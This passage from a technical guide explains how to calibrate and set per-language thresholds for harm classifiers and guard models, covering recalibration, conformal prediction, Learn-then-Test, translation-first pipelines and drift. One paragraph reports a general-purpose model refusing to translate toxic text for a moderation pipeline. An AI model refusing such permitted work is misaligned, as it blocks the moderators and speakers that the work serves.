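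This flexibility helps when the reliability diagram has an odd shape, but it requires more labels. In the example, two harmful texts are enough to give every high score a probability of 100%. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of multilingual question answering, fitted isotonic regression and temperature scaling on 15,000 examples from one benchmark and 12,000 from another. Few platforms have that many labels in Javanese, so Platt scaling is usually the safer choice for a shifted score.

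### Results on guard models

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of these repairs on guard models. They measured nine models, including several versions of Llama Guard, and found most of them overconfident. Even the best had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on chatbots' answers.

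Temperature scaling helped only a little. Average ECE fell by at most 2.2 points on prompts and 3.3 points on answers, and for the model MD-Judge it rose by 3.1 points on answers. Two years later, Hu found that using one temperature per model cut ECE to between about a sixth and a third of its original value.

The main reason for this difference is probably the choice of texts. Hu fitted each temperature on half of a pool of items and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on XSTest, a small set of prompts that includes many harmless ones that look harmful, and then applied it to all the other test sets. The first Llama Guard's ECE dropped from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest itself, but only from 68.1% to 66.7% on harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. The two studies also tested mostly different models, but Liu and colleagues' own results show that an operator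 shouldn't expect a correction fitted on one mix of texts to work on another.

Liu and colleagues also tried two methods that need no labels. *Contextual calibration* gives the guard model an empty input, such as a single space, and treats any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as bias. It then divides the model's probabilities for real texts by its probabilities for the empty input. This adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can correct a shift.

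Contextual calibration is risky because it can change scores drastically. Llama Guard 2 gave a single space a 98.9% chance of being safe and so a 1.1% chance of being unsafe. Dividing a text's safe and unsafe probabilities by those figures, then rescaling them to add up to 100%, raises a 5% chance of being unsafe to 83%. This reduced the model's ECE on HarmBench's harmful prompts from 30.3% to 14.8%, but raised it from 13.7% to 39.4% on a test set from OpenAI. Averaged across all sets of prompts, contextual calibration reduced ECE for five of six models, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. On chatbots' answers, it made calibration worse for seven of nine models.

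*Batch calibration* uses the average prediction over many unlabeled texts in place of an empty input. It treats a high average as bias, even when most of the texts are harmful. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of harmful prompts, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%. On a platform, it could correct for a real difference in prevalence between two languages as if it were a shift in the scores.

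Later work, such as *UniGuard* (2026), mainly uses these methods for comparison. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) also found that temperature scaling reduced overconfidence in guard models. But training the models to be robust to changes in wording improved calibration by as much or more, even though that was not the aim.

### A separate temperature for each language

Du and colleagues tested whether each language needs its own temperature. For each of 13 languages other than English, they pooled all the held-out items and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), then averaged the results. Most of the items came from tasks unrelated to harm.

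| Models (number) | No scaling | Temperature from 500 English items | From 50 items in the language | From 200 items | From 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (25) | 4.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Based on Gemma 4 (13) | 4.0% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Based on Qwen3.8 (8) | 4.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Based on Qwen3.5 (2) | 4.8% | 13.6% | 9.7% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Combinations of two models (2) | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

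Fitting a temperature on 500 labeled items in each language reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.1% to 2.9%, but fitting it on 50 items brought no improvement. For most models, the English temperature worked better than one fitted on 50 items in the target language, so an operator with very few Tamil labels may do better to start with the English temperature.

Recalibration made the two Qwen3.5 models' scores less well calibrated. Every fitted temperature roughly doubled their ECE or raised it further, even though a temperature of 1 would have left it unchanged. This is possibly because the usual fitting rule maximizes the likelihood of the labels, which a few very confident mistakes can dominate, rather than minimizing ECE directly. An operator should therefore measure calibration on new texts before and after recalibrating, and keep the original scores if they were better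 calibrated.

A single temperature per language also averages over tasks. Overconfidence in Swahili grew most on safety tasks, so a temperature that suits Swahili in general would leave a moderation system overconfident. The labeled items used to fit it should therefore come from the moderation task.

### When harm is rarer than in the training data

If only prevalence differs, the operator can correct the scores without new labels for recalibration. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is harmful are the product of two factors:

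$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid s)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid s)} = \frac{P(s\mid\text{harmful})}{P(s\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor compares how often harmful and harmless texts get the score $s$, and it doesn't depend on prevalence. To move from an old prevalence $\pi_0$ to a new one $\pi_1$, the operator therefore multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

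Suppose a classifier's scores are calibrated on data in which half the texts are harmful, but only 2% of texts on a platform are harmful. A score of 0.7 means odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33, on the calibration data. The prior odds of harm are 1 in that data and 0.02 to 0.98, or 0.0204, on the platform. The corrected odds are therefore 2.33 × 0.0204 = 0.048, a probability of about 4.5%. A text needs a score of 0.991 to have a 70% chance of being harmful on the platform.

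Hu's recalibrated scores would need this correction too, since half of the items in that benchmark are harmful. But the formula assumes that the platform's texts resemble the benchmark's. The benchmark probably has a larger share of hard negatives, in which case the corrected probabilities would be too low. The operator also has to know what share of the platform's texts are harmful.

The correction is also the wrong choice for an operator who wants equal recall. In the bell-curve model, a text at the English threshold has a 29% chance of being harmful. If prevalence falls to 1% in the second language and the operator keeps the cut-off at 29% after correcting the scores, the raw threshold rises from 1.645 to 2.84. Recall drops from 64% to 20%, and the false positive rate from 5% to 0.2%. Precision is 47%, below the 59% in English. The cost rule favors the higher raw threshold, but keeping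 the old one would leave recall at 64%.

### Why recalibration cannot restore separation

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive $a$) are strictly increasing functions: if one text scores higher than another before the correction, it still does afterwards. For any such function $g$ and threshold $t$,

$$g(s) \ge g(t) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad s \ge t.$$

Every threshold on the recalibrated scores flags the same texts as some threshold on the original scores. The operator has the same choice of recall and false positive rates as before, and AUROC is identical. Isotonic regression can give several different scores the same value, which removes some possible thresholds.

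Recalibration can show the trade-off between recall and false positives, but it can't improve it. In the bell-curve model, when harmful texts have a mean score of 1, perfect recalibration converts a raw score of 1.645 to a 26% chance of harm. A cut-off at 29% then gives 21% recall. To get back to 64%, the operator has to lower the raw threshold to 0.645, which raises the false positive rate from 5% to 26% and cuts precision to 21%.

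These limits apply within one group. Recalibrating English and Javanese separately can move a Javanese text above an English one in a ranking of all texts, which is how the method corrects a shift between languages. But the order of the Javanese texts relative to each other doesn't change, so AUROC within Javanese stays the same.

### Calibrating overlapping groups

A Javanese comment about Muslims belongs to both a language group and a subject group, and recalibrating scores for one group can miscalibrate them for the other. Even scores that are calibrated for every language and every subject can be badly wrong for a particular combination of the two. In this invented example, the classifier gives a score of 0.4 to all 400 comments, 100 for each combination of language and subject.

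| Share actually harmful | About religion | About other subjects | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Javanese | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Both languages | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The score is right for each language overall and each subject overall, but it is off by 20 points in each of the four combinations of language and subject. *Multicalibration* requires scores to be calibrated within many groups at once, and the groups can overlap. Here the groups would have to include those four combinations.

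*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and a way to repair an existing classifier. For each group, the software sorts the scores into intervals and compares the average score in each interval with the actual share of harmful texts. It finds the interval with the largest gap and shifts the scores there by that amount. For instance, if the Javanese comments about religion in one interval have an average score of 0.4 and 60% of them are harmful, it adds 0.2 to their scores. Then it checks every group again, because the correction may have widened a gap in another group, and repeats until all gaps are small. The process ends because each correction reduces the average squared error. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) includes code for the search step.

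Listing every group by hand is impractical for a platform with dozens of languages. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from researchers at Meta in which the operator names only the features that matter, such as country and age. The software trains decision trees on those features and the current score to find where the scores are wrong, adds the corrections to the log-odds, and repeats with the new scores. It stops when the predictions no longer improve on held-out data. If the first round doesn't help, it keeps the original scores.

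In live tests at Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. In a set of more than 120 models, it improved expected calibration error for 86%. Tax and colleagues work for Meta, which uses the method, and they don't report separate results for content moderation.

MCGrad also improved a measure of ranking, the area under the precision–recall curve, for 77% of those models. Unlike an increasing function of the score alone, MCGrad can change the ranking because it also uses other features. In the invented example, all comments start with the same score, so AUROC is 0.5. It rises to 0.71 once two cells move to 0.6 and the others to 0.2. Recalibration can therefore recover some lost separation if language, subject or another feature carries information that the classifier didn't use.

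A single correction for all comments does little for small groups. When Surana fitted one temperature to the toxicity classifier trained on Civil Comments, the best value was 1.0, which changes nothing, because comments that mention no group dominated the fit and the classifier was already well calibrated on them. Equal calibration across groups also doesn't guarantee good calibration. Surana tried a training method that puts extra weight on whichever group has the highest loss. The differences in calibration between groups were no longer significant, but only because calibration error on comments that mention no group had risen from 1.0% to 11.8%.

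### Training for better separation

When a classifier separates harmful and harmless texts poorly and no other feature helps, the operator needs to train it differently or use a different model. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, show how much the mix of training languages can matter. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a language model's internal activations whether it would solve a mathematics problem. Classifiers trained only on English still ranked problems usefully in nine other languages, but their probabilities were less accurate there. Spreading the same number of training examples over ten languages cut calibration error by 38% to 69% and improved the ranking.

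More training data in the weaker language helps, but with diminishing returns. Du and colleagues trained the Qwen3.8 base model on 24,000 English examples from various tasks, and its accuracy was 19.6 points lower in Tamil than in English. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with Tamil ones reduced the gap to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. Gemma 4 had a gap of only 3.9 points before any such training, so changing the base model reduced the gap more than any amount of Tamil data they tried.

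Accuracy on toxicity was particularly hard to improve. Training on English mathematics problems raised Qwen3.8's accuracy on Tamil ones from 56% to 84%, but its accuracy on Tamil toxicity was 53% without training on English toxicity examples and 50% with it. Adding Tamil examples from other tasks brought it to only 54% or 55%. None of these runs included Tamil toxicity examples, so they don't show how much labeled ones would have helped.

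## Setting a threshold for each language or category

Once an operator has decided which rate should match across languages or harm categories, it can set the thresholds from labeled texts, with or without recalibrating the scores. Hitting the target rate on new texts is harder than hitting it on the labeled ones, and some targets require far more human review in some languages than in others.

### A target for false positives

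To get the same false positive rate in every language, the operator scores a sample of harmless texts in each one and sets the threshold at a high quantile of those scores:

$$t_g = Q_{1-\alpha}\bigl(\{s_i : \text{text } i \text{ is harmless and belongs to group } g\}\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate. With 2,000 harmless Javanese comments and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 20th-highest score, since 20 of the 2,000 comments reach it.

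*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* uses this method to detect hidden marks in AI-written text in 11 languages. The researchers set one shared threshold on unmarked texts from all languages and a separate threshold for each language. For one combination of watermark and text generator, the shared threshold detected no marked texts in any language, although AUROC averaged 0.986. Separate thresholds raised the average detection rate to 80%. For another combination, the rate rose from 22% to 79%. In the other 16 combinations tested on the same prompts, the average detection rate changed by about ten percentage points or less.

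A shared threshold can fail badly in one language because a pooled rate averages over all of them. When 11 languages contribute equally many texts, a pooled rate of 1% can mean a rate of 11% in one language if the rate in the other ten is zero. One language whose unmarked texts score near the top of the scale can also raise the threshold for all the others.

The study required at least 200 unmarked texts to target a 1% false positive rate. With 200 texts, the threshold is the second-highest score, and the true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 2.8%. With 2,000 texts, the range narrows to between 0.6% and 1.5%.

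Harmless texts are easy to find. In a stream where 0.1% of texts are harmful, an operator can set the threshold without labeling any texts, by flagging the 1% with the highest scores. At most a tenth of those flags can be correct, so the false positive rate is between 0.9% and 1%. One sample of harmless texts also works for every harm category, because each text gets a score in each category. But a system with many categories needs a lower false positive rate for each one, which takes a larger sample to measure.

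To get equal recall, the operator uses the scores of harmful texts instead. If the target is 80%, the threshold is the score that 80% of those texts reach. Harmful texts are much harder to collect, and a sample of texts that the classifier has already flagged would put the threshold too high.

### A target for precision or selective error

To meet a precision target, the operator sorts the labeled texts by score and finds the lowest threshold at which enough of the flagged texts are harmful. For a confidence gate, the operator finds the lowest threshold that keeps selective error within a limit, such as 5%. Choosing the lowest threshold lets the system handle as many texts as possible.

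Yao and colleagues ran an exploratory test of this with OpenAI's interface, using 150 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages. They fitted thresholds on 83 requests per language and checked them on the other 67. The English threshold was 0.74. On the new requests, it produced no errors in English, but its error rate exceeded the 5% limit in 12 of the 51 languages, including Albanian, at 11%.

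Giving each language its own threshold didn't solve the problem. These thresholds exceeded the budget in 17 languages, although the excess could be due to chance in all but Norwegian. The researchers then split the 150 requests into random halves 200 times. Counting each language in each split as one case, thresholds fitted on 75 labels in the language missed the target in 47% of cases, compared with 69% for the English threshold.

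Small samples fail partly because a bad threshold can look good by chance. Suppose 8% of the answers above some threshold are wrong. If the labeled sample contains 40 such answers, there is a 37% chance that at most two of them are wrong, which would put the threshold within the 5% budget. With 400 answers, the chance of passing is about 1%. The fitting rule makes this worse because it tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes, which has often passed by chance.

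With more labels, thresholds exceed the 5% error target by less, but almost as often. In the main sample of 1,000 requests per language, Yao and colleagues found that thresholds fitted on 500 labels still exceeded 5% error in about half of cases, although the average error was 5.1% to 5.2%. A threshold set to give exactly 5% error will produce slightly more than that about as often as slightly less.

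Du and colleagues report only the average, which makes the same method look more reliable. They aimed for 95% accuracy among accepted answers. Accuracy on new items was 93.7% with 50 labels per language, 94.7% with 200, and 94.9% with 500. A few hundred labels per language are therefore enough to get close to the target on average. But an operator who has promised a regulator or customer at most 5% error in every language needs a safety margin.

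### What equal precision costs

Setting thresholds for equal precision also means more human review wherever the model is weaker. In Du and colleagues' tests, the thresholds that gave 95% accuracy in English accepted 85% of answers. Restoring 95% accuracy in other languages lowered that share to 73% on average and 60% in Tamil.

At the English threshold, the gate accepted about 80 of every 100 Tamil answers, and eight of those were wrong. At the stricter threshold, it accepted 60, and three were wrong. The operator avoided five errors by sending 20 more answers to a person, or four extra reviews per error avoided. This is worthwhile if preventing one wrong decision justifies four more reviews and enough people who read Tamil are available to do them.

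Yao and colleagues found differences just as large. With a separate threshold for each language, set to give 5% error on half of the 1,000 requests, OpenAI's model handled 58% of English requests and 41% in the average other language. The figures were 81% and 63% for Microsoft's model, and 87% and 68% for Perplexity's. OpenAI's model handled only 10% of Javanese requests. Javanese speakers would have got answers about as accurate as English speakers did, but they would have had to wait for a person about 90% of the time.

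### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test is a method that gives the operator a guarantee about the error rate on new texts. Yao and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Choose an error budget, here 5%, and an acceptable risk of breaking it, here 10%.
2. List the thresholds to consider before looking at the labels. They used the 50 values from 0.50 to 0.99.
3. For each threshold $t$, count the labeled requests that the gate would handle, $n_t$, and the errors among them, $e_t$.
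4. Calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5%:

$$p_t = P\bigl(\text{Bin}(n_t,\, 0.05) \le e_t\bigr)$$

5. Certify the threshold if $p_t$ is small enough, and use the lowest certified threshold. If none passes, send everything to a person.

A single threshold passes if $p_t$ is at most 0.1. With no errors at all, $p_t$ is $0.95^{n_t}$, so the number of handled requests must satisfy

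$$0.95^{n} \le 0.1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.95} = 44.9.$$

The gate therefore needs at least 45 handled requests without a mistake. With one mistake, it needs 77.

But testing 50 thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* accounts for this by dividing the acceptable risk by the number of tests, so each test may have at most a $0.1/50 = 0.002$ chance of passing a bad threshold. Since $\ln 0.002 / \ln 0.95$ is 121.2, a threshold then needs 122 handled requests without a mistake to pass.

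The *fixed-sequence* version needs no such correction. It starts at 0.99 and works down, testing each threshold at the full 10% level and stopping at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. But one failure at a high threshold ends the procedure, even if lower thresholds would have passed.

With 83 labels per language, neither version certified anything. The Bonferroni version needs more handled requests than there were labels, and at 0.99 the gate handled at most 26 requests in any language. In the larger sample, the fixed-sequence version did better:

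| Labels per language | Certified, OpenAI | Certified, Microsoft | Certified, Perplexity | Ordinary fitted thresholds that missed 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% | 54–62% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% | 53–59% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% | 50–53% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% | 49–53% |

The Bonferroni version certified at most 23% of cases even with 500 labels. Yao and colleagues also cite Messoudi and Mansar (2026), who found that ordinary fitted thresholds exceeded the error limit about half the time, compared with 7.8% for Learn-then-Test.

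The guarantee is more useful in languages where the model is already good. On Perplexity's model with 500 labels, the method certified a threshold for English in every split but for Khmer in only 12% of splits. When failures to certify are counted as zero, the certified gates handled 78% of requests in English and an average of 46% across the other languages.

The result also depends on which threshold the method tests first. When the researchers added a threshold of 1.00 to the top of the list, the method certified nothing for Microsoft or Perplexity. Their models never return a probability of exactly one, so the first test had no requests to count and failed. An operator can avoid this by using separate, unlabeled traffic to check how many texts each threshold would handle, then starting at one that handles enough.

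Labeling only requests that the gate would handle also saves work, because requests that score below the lowest threshold on the list don't affect the test. At a threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's model handled 27% of Javanese requests, so an operator who labels random requests needs about 167 of them to get 45 handled ones.

The test also works for false positive rates. To certify a rate of at most 1% with the same 10% risk, a classifier must flag none of 230 random harmless texts. For a rate of at most 0.1%, it must flag none of about 2,300.

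A platform with 50 languages and 10 harm categories would need 500 thresholds, which at 300 labels each comes to 150,000 labels. The guarantee also applies to each threshold separately, so if each of 50 languages has a 10% risk of exceeding its error limit, up to five could exceed it on average.

### Conformal thresholds

*Conformal prediction* is another way to set a threshold with a guarantee. It needs fewer labelled examples because its guarantee is weaker. It gives each text a set of possible labels, large enough to contain the true one in, say, 90% of cases. Vangala and Navya (2026) used it in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* to decide which texts to send to a person.

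The operator takes $n$ labeled texts and calculates $s_i = 1 - \hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$ for each, where $\hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high value means that the classifier thought the true label unlikely. The cut-off is the $k$-th smallest of these values, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and $\alpha = 0.1$ for a 90% promise. With 100 labeled comments, it is the 91st smallest. Suppose that value is 0.7. The set for a new comment then contains every label with a probability of at least $1 - 0.7$, or 0.3. A comment with a 75% chance of being a threat and a 25% chance of not being one gets the set {threat}, and the system acts on it. A comment with chances of 60% and 40% gets both labels and goes to a person.

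Vangala and Navya tested a simple classifier that trains in minutes on one processor core. They used it to classify news topics in 16 languages (mostly African) and the sentiment of tweets in 14. They compared a single cut-off, calculated from all languages combined, to a separate cut-off for each language. *Set coverage* is the share of texts whose set of predicted labels contains the true label, which is different from the coverage of a gate.

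| News articles | Shared cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Set coverage, all languages | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Set coverage, Somali | 77.5% | 89–91% |
| Somali articles sent to a person | 9.5% | 42.9% |
| Accuracy of automatic Somali labels | 79.5% | 94.4% |
| All articles sent to a person | 6.6% | 10.1% |

The shared cut-off met its target on average but missed it badly for Somali. Setting a separate cut-off for each language fixed this with a modest increase in human review overall, but most of the increase was in a few languages. On tweets, where the classifier was much weaker, separate cut-offs sent about 85% of Amharic and Xitsonga posts to human review, compared with 35% of Igbo posts.

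The system labels a text automatically only if the set contains exactly one label, so an automatic label is wrong only when the set misses the true label. The promise therefore limits wrong automatic labels to 10% of *all* texts, but the error rate among automatic labels can be much higher. Two of the tweet languages, Oromo and Tigrinya, had no training data. With the shared cut-off, the system automatically labeled only 9.3% of Oromo tweets, and only 34% of those labels were right. Wrong automatic labels made up about 6% of all Oromo tweets, within the promised 10%, even though the classifier did no better than guessing.

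The guarantee is even less useful for rare harms, because a classifier can meet it without ever applying the "threat" label. To protect the targets of threats, the operator has to calculate a separate cut-off for that label, using only examples labeled as threats.

Vangala and Navya conclude that 100 to 200 labels per language are enough, whereas Yao and colleagues often needed 300 or more, mostly because the guarantees differ. A conformal cut-off reaches 90% coverage on average across the samples an operator might draw, but coverage from any one sample can be lower. The standard deviation of set coverage was 2 points with 200 labels, 3 with 100 and 6 with 20, so an unlucky operator with 20 labels could easily end up near 80%. Learn-then-Test limits the risk that a sample produces a cut-off that misses the target. Yao and colleagues also applied it to the error rate among handled requests,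 which is harder to control.

The labeled texts must also resemble the texts the system will classify. When Vangala and Navya set the cut-offs on the tweet data's official development set and tested them on its official test set, set coverage in Moroccan Arabic fell to 80%. When they mixed the two sets and split them at random, coverage was 90%.

### Equal set coverage or equal set size

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, explain why a shared cut-off looks good in the total. If $p_g$ is a group's share of the texts and $C_g$ is its set coverage, then with enough data

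$$\sum_g p_g\,\bigl(C_g - (1-\alpha)\bigr) = 0.$$

An excess in one group has to offset any shortfall in another. If 80% of texts are in English and 20% in Somali, set coverage can be 93% in English and 78% in Somali, which gives 90% overall. The smaller a language's share of the texts, the less its shortfall affects the figures for other languages.

Separate cut-offs remove the shortfall in coverage but make the sets larger where the model is weaker. Gao and colleagues prove that equal coverage and equal set size generally conflict. If the groups that need a looser cut-off already have larger sets than other groups at the same cut-off, equal coverage requires unequal set sizes. Forcing the sets to have the same average size makes coverage unequal again.

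The conflict was small in their experiments. When a model guessed people's professions from short biographies, a shared cut-off moved set coverage for men and women only about 0.15 percentage points from the target. Across ten genres of text in an inference task, set coverage typically deviated by 1.5 points, and making set sizes equal moved it by 2.1 points. Somali was 12.5 points below the target in Vangala and Navya's test, so the conflict is probably much larger between languages than between genres or between men and women.

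Yao and colleagues observed the conflict when they applied the conformal method to OpenAI's results. Separate cut-offs brought set coverage to at least 91% in every language, but 56% of English requests got a single-label set, compared with 7% of Swahili requests and 5% of Javanese ones. The gap between English and the lowest language grew from 30 points with a shared cut-off to 51 with separate ones. Part of this increase came from rounding, because OpenAI returns probabilities to two decimals and many cut-offs were so loose that any intent with a probability of 0.01 entered the set. With a different way of scoring the labels, the gap grew only from 30 to 35 points.

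Some researchers would give up equal set coverage instead. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports experiments in which people used prediction sets to make decisions. It recommends equalizing either the average set size or the share of single-label sets across groups, because both are more closely related to how well people decide than set coverage is. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) also prioritizes equal set size, by clustering similar cases regardless of their group.

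This advice suits a moderator who decides after seeing the suggested labels. It suits a gate less well, because nobody checks a text once its set contains a single label. If a platform gave Javanese and English comments the same share of single-label sets, it would automate more wrong decisions in Javanese. Where the software acts alone, controlling the error rate is more important than equalizing that share, even if some languages need more review.

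### Pooling languages with few labels

Many platforms can't label hundreds of texts in every language, and separate conformal cut-offs are useless with too few labelled texts. With eight labelled texts and a 90% guarantee, the cut-off would have to be the ninth-smallest of eight values. The only set that meets the guarantee then contains every possible label, so every text goes to a person. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) includes an example with 200 samples. Calibrating every combination of groups separately produced sets averaging 3.98 labels for one group, compared with 1.76 for a shared cut-off. The paper's method, which adjusts only for the groups that seem to need it, produced an average of 1.87.

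An operator can also pool the labels of similar languages, and language families are an obvious first grouping. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* found that most of the differences in detection were between families rather than within them. But only two of the eight families tested had more than one language, and the task was watermark detection, not harm detection.

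Yao and colleagues' results show that language family alone is a poor guide to which languages should share a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's model handled 51% of Danish requests, 49% of Norwegian and 52% of Swedish, so a single threshold for the three would be reasonable. But it handled 52% of requests in Indonesian and 27% in Javanese, which are related and share many speakers. Microsoft's model handled 56% in Kannada and 33% in Tamil, both Dravidian languages. Pooling these languages by family would give Javanese and Tamil speakers a threshold better suited to other languages.

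Pooling languages is safer when the model has similar accuracy and similar scores in each of them, and when the operator uses one set of labels to choose the groups and another to fit the thresholds. The operator should also give each language equal weight. If it combines 5,000 Indonesian labels with 100 Javanese ones without weighting them, the Indonesian labels will almost entirely determine the threshold.

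### Translating into English first

An operator can avoid setting a separate threshold for each language by translating every text into English and applying the English classifier and threshold. Yao and colleagues did this with all 50,000 non-English requests in their main sample, using a small OpenAI model to translate.

| Difference between English and other languages, in points | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
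|---|---|---|---|
| At 0.9, when both versions are correct: original text | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| At 0.9, when both versions are correct: translated text | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Coverage at 5% error: original text | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| Coverage at 5% error: translated text | 13.7 | 6.7 | 10.8 |

At a threshold of 0.9, translation nearly eliminated the difference in coverage between English and the other languages. On OpenAI's model, coverage rose from 36% to 58% in Swahili and from 27% to 57% in Javanese, close to the 59% in English. But when every language had to meet the same 5% error target, English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points.

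The likely reason is that translation makes the text easier to read but can change its meaning. A mistranslated request can still be a clear English sentence, which the classifier then confidently misjudges. On OpenAI's model, selective error in Swahili rose from 5.8% to 7.1% after translation. An operator who translates should check the error rate on translated texts, because the English threshold may not be safe for them.

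The test may overstate the benefit of translation because the requests were originally in English. About 18% of the translations reproduced the original English exactly, apart from case, punctuation and spacing. Excluding those made little difference. Translation also helped with 3,200 requests that native speakers had written in five African languages, raising the accuracy of Microsoft's model from 70% to 92%.

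Harmful text is harder to translate than voice commands. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on toxicity in 17 languages, using comments and posts that people had written and labeled. They compared the best combination of a translator and an English classifier with the best classifier that worked on the original text.

Translation had a higher AUROC in 13 of 16 languages when the competing classifier had been trained on a different kind of text, but in only three of seven when that classifier had been trained on the same dataset. The comparison somewhat favored translation, which had more combinations from which to pick the best, but translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when the researchers fixed the competing classifier. An operator should therefore try translation for languages where it lacks good training data, and should probably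 train a classifier where it has such data.

Translation helped most in languages with plenty of online text and good translators, so it could widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages. Slurs and taboos often have no English equivalent. Bell and colleagues also found that a general-purpose language model, Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes refused to translate toxic text, most often in Thai. If the software passes the refusal to the classifier, the classifier scores a polite, harmless sentence instead of the toxic comment. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language, and the retrained model translated all the previously refused texts that the annotators checked. An operator can also send refusals straight to a reviewer.

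AUROC measures ranking, so these results don't show whether one threshold would work for translated text in all 17 languages. If a translator softens insults, the translated texts may keep their order but all score lower, and a threshold set on original English comments would miss more insults. The operator can correct for this by fitting the threshold on translated texts, but that again requires labels in each language.

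### Unknown, mixed and misidentified languages

Separate thresholds for each language require software that identifies the language of a text, and Vangala and Navya point out that this software is less reliable for languages with little data. If it misidentifies a text, the classifier applies the threshold for the wrong language. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of Javanese threats at the Javanese threshold and 50% at the Indonesian one. If the software mistakes one in five Javanese threats for Indonesian, recall falls to 74%. The misidentified threats are probably also harder than average to classify, since short comments, slang and unusual spelling are difficult for both kinds of software.

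An operator can allow for some of this by fitting each threshold on the texts that the software identifies as Javanese, including texts in other languages that it misidentifies. Both the conformal guarantee and Learn-then-Test then hold for that group, because they work for any group that the operator can recognize in advance. They don't protect Javanese speakers whose comments the software identifies as Indonesian. To find out how often the classifier is wrong about those comments, someone has to label a sample by its true language.

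Comments that mix languages can form their own group if there are enough of them. Otherwise, the operator can compare the thresholds of the languages involved. For example, a comment that mixes Javanese and Indonesian can go to a reviewer if its harm score of 0.6 is over the Javanese threshold but under the Indonesian one. For a confidence gate, the higher of the two thresholds is the safer choice. Translation can avoid the problem, since a translator doesn't necessarily need to be told which language a comment is in, and Yao and colleagues didn't name the language in their instructions.

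A language with no labels shouldn't get the shared threshold by default. That policy produced the automatic Oromo labels that were right a third of the time. With a threshold fitted on a few hundred Oromo tweets, the same system sent 97% of them to a person. A platform without Oromo reviewers can't do that, so it has to choose between translating the posts, using software that performs close to chance, and leaving the posts unmoderated until someone reports them.

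## Keeping thresholds valid as models and language change

A threshold that gives a 5% false positive rate in every language today may not do so next year. The vendor may replace the classifier, people may post more abuse or change how they write, and the platform may change its rules. Researchers call such changes drift. The table applies four such changes to the bell-curve model from the section on recalibration, with 10% of texts harmful at the start and the threshold fixed at 1.645.

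| Change | Flag rate | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 5% | 64% | 59% |
| The vendor's update lowers every score by 0.5 | 5.9% | 1.6% | 44% | 75% |
| A fifth of harmful texts switch to code words that score like harmless text | 9.7% | 5% | 52% | 54% |
| An event doubles the share of harmful texts | 16.8% | 5% | 64% | 76% |
| The policy stops covering a quarter of the harmful texts, whatever their scores | 10.9% | 6.6% | 64% | 44% |

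An operator who checked only precision would think the vendor's update had improved the system, although it now misses more than half of the harm. After the policy change, the classifier flags the same texts as before, but more of those flags are mistakes under the new rules.

The same change can affect languages differently. If harmful texts in a second language have a mean score of only 1, the vendor's update halves recall there, from 26% to 13%, while recall in English falls by less than a third. Real updates are also uneven. When OpenAI replaced its moderation model in September 2024, the new one did 42% better overall on a test of 40 languages, but 6.4 times as well in Telugu and 5.6 times as well in Bengali. A developer who had tuned a threshold for Telugu on the old model had good reason to tune it again.

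People sometimes change their wording to avoid being flagged by a classifier. The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) reports that Dooz, a Palestinian news outlet, writes "the Greens" for Hamas and "the region" for Gaza to avoid Instagram's filters. If enough people writing harmless posts do this, the false positive rate falls even though the classifier hasn't improved.

Labels can go out of date within weeks. After Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta removed all videos that showed identifiable hostages at the moment of their kidnapping. Around October 20, it began allowing selected accounts to post them to condemn the attack or raise awareness, and on November 16 it extended this exception to all users. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes this sequence in its ruling *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*. A removal that annotators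 would have marked as correct in early October could count as a mistake six weeks later.

### Silent updates to Perspective

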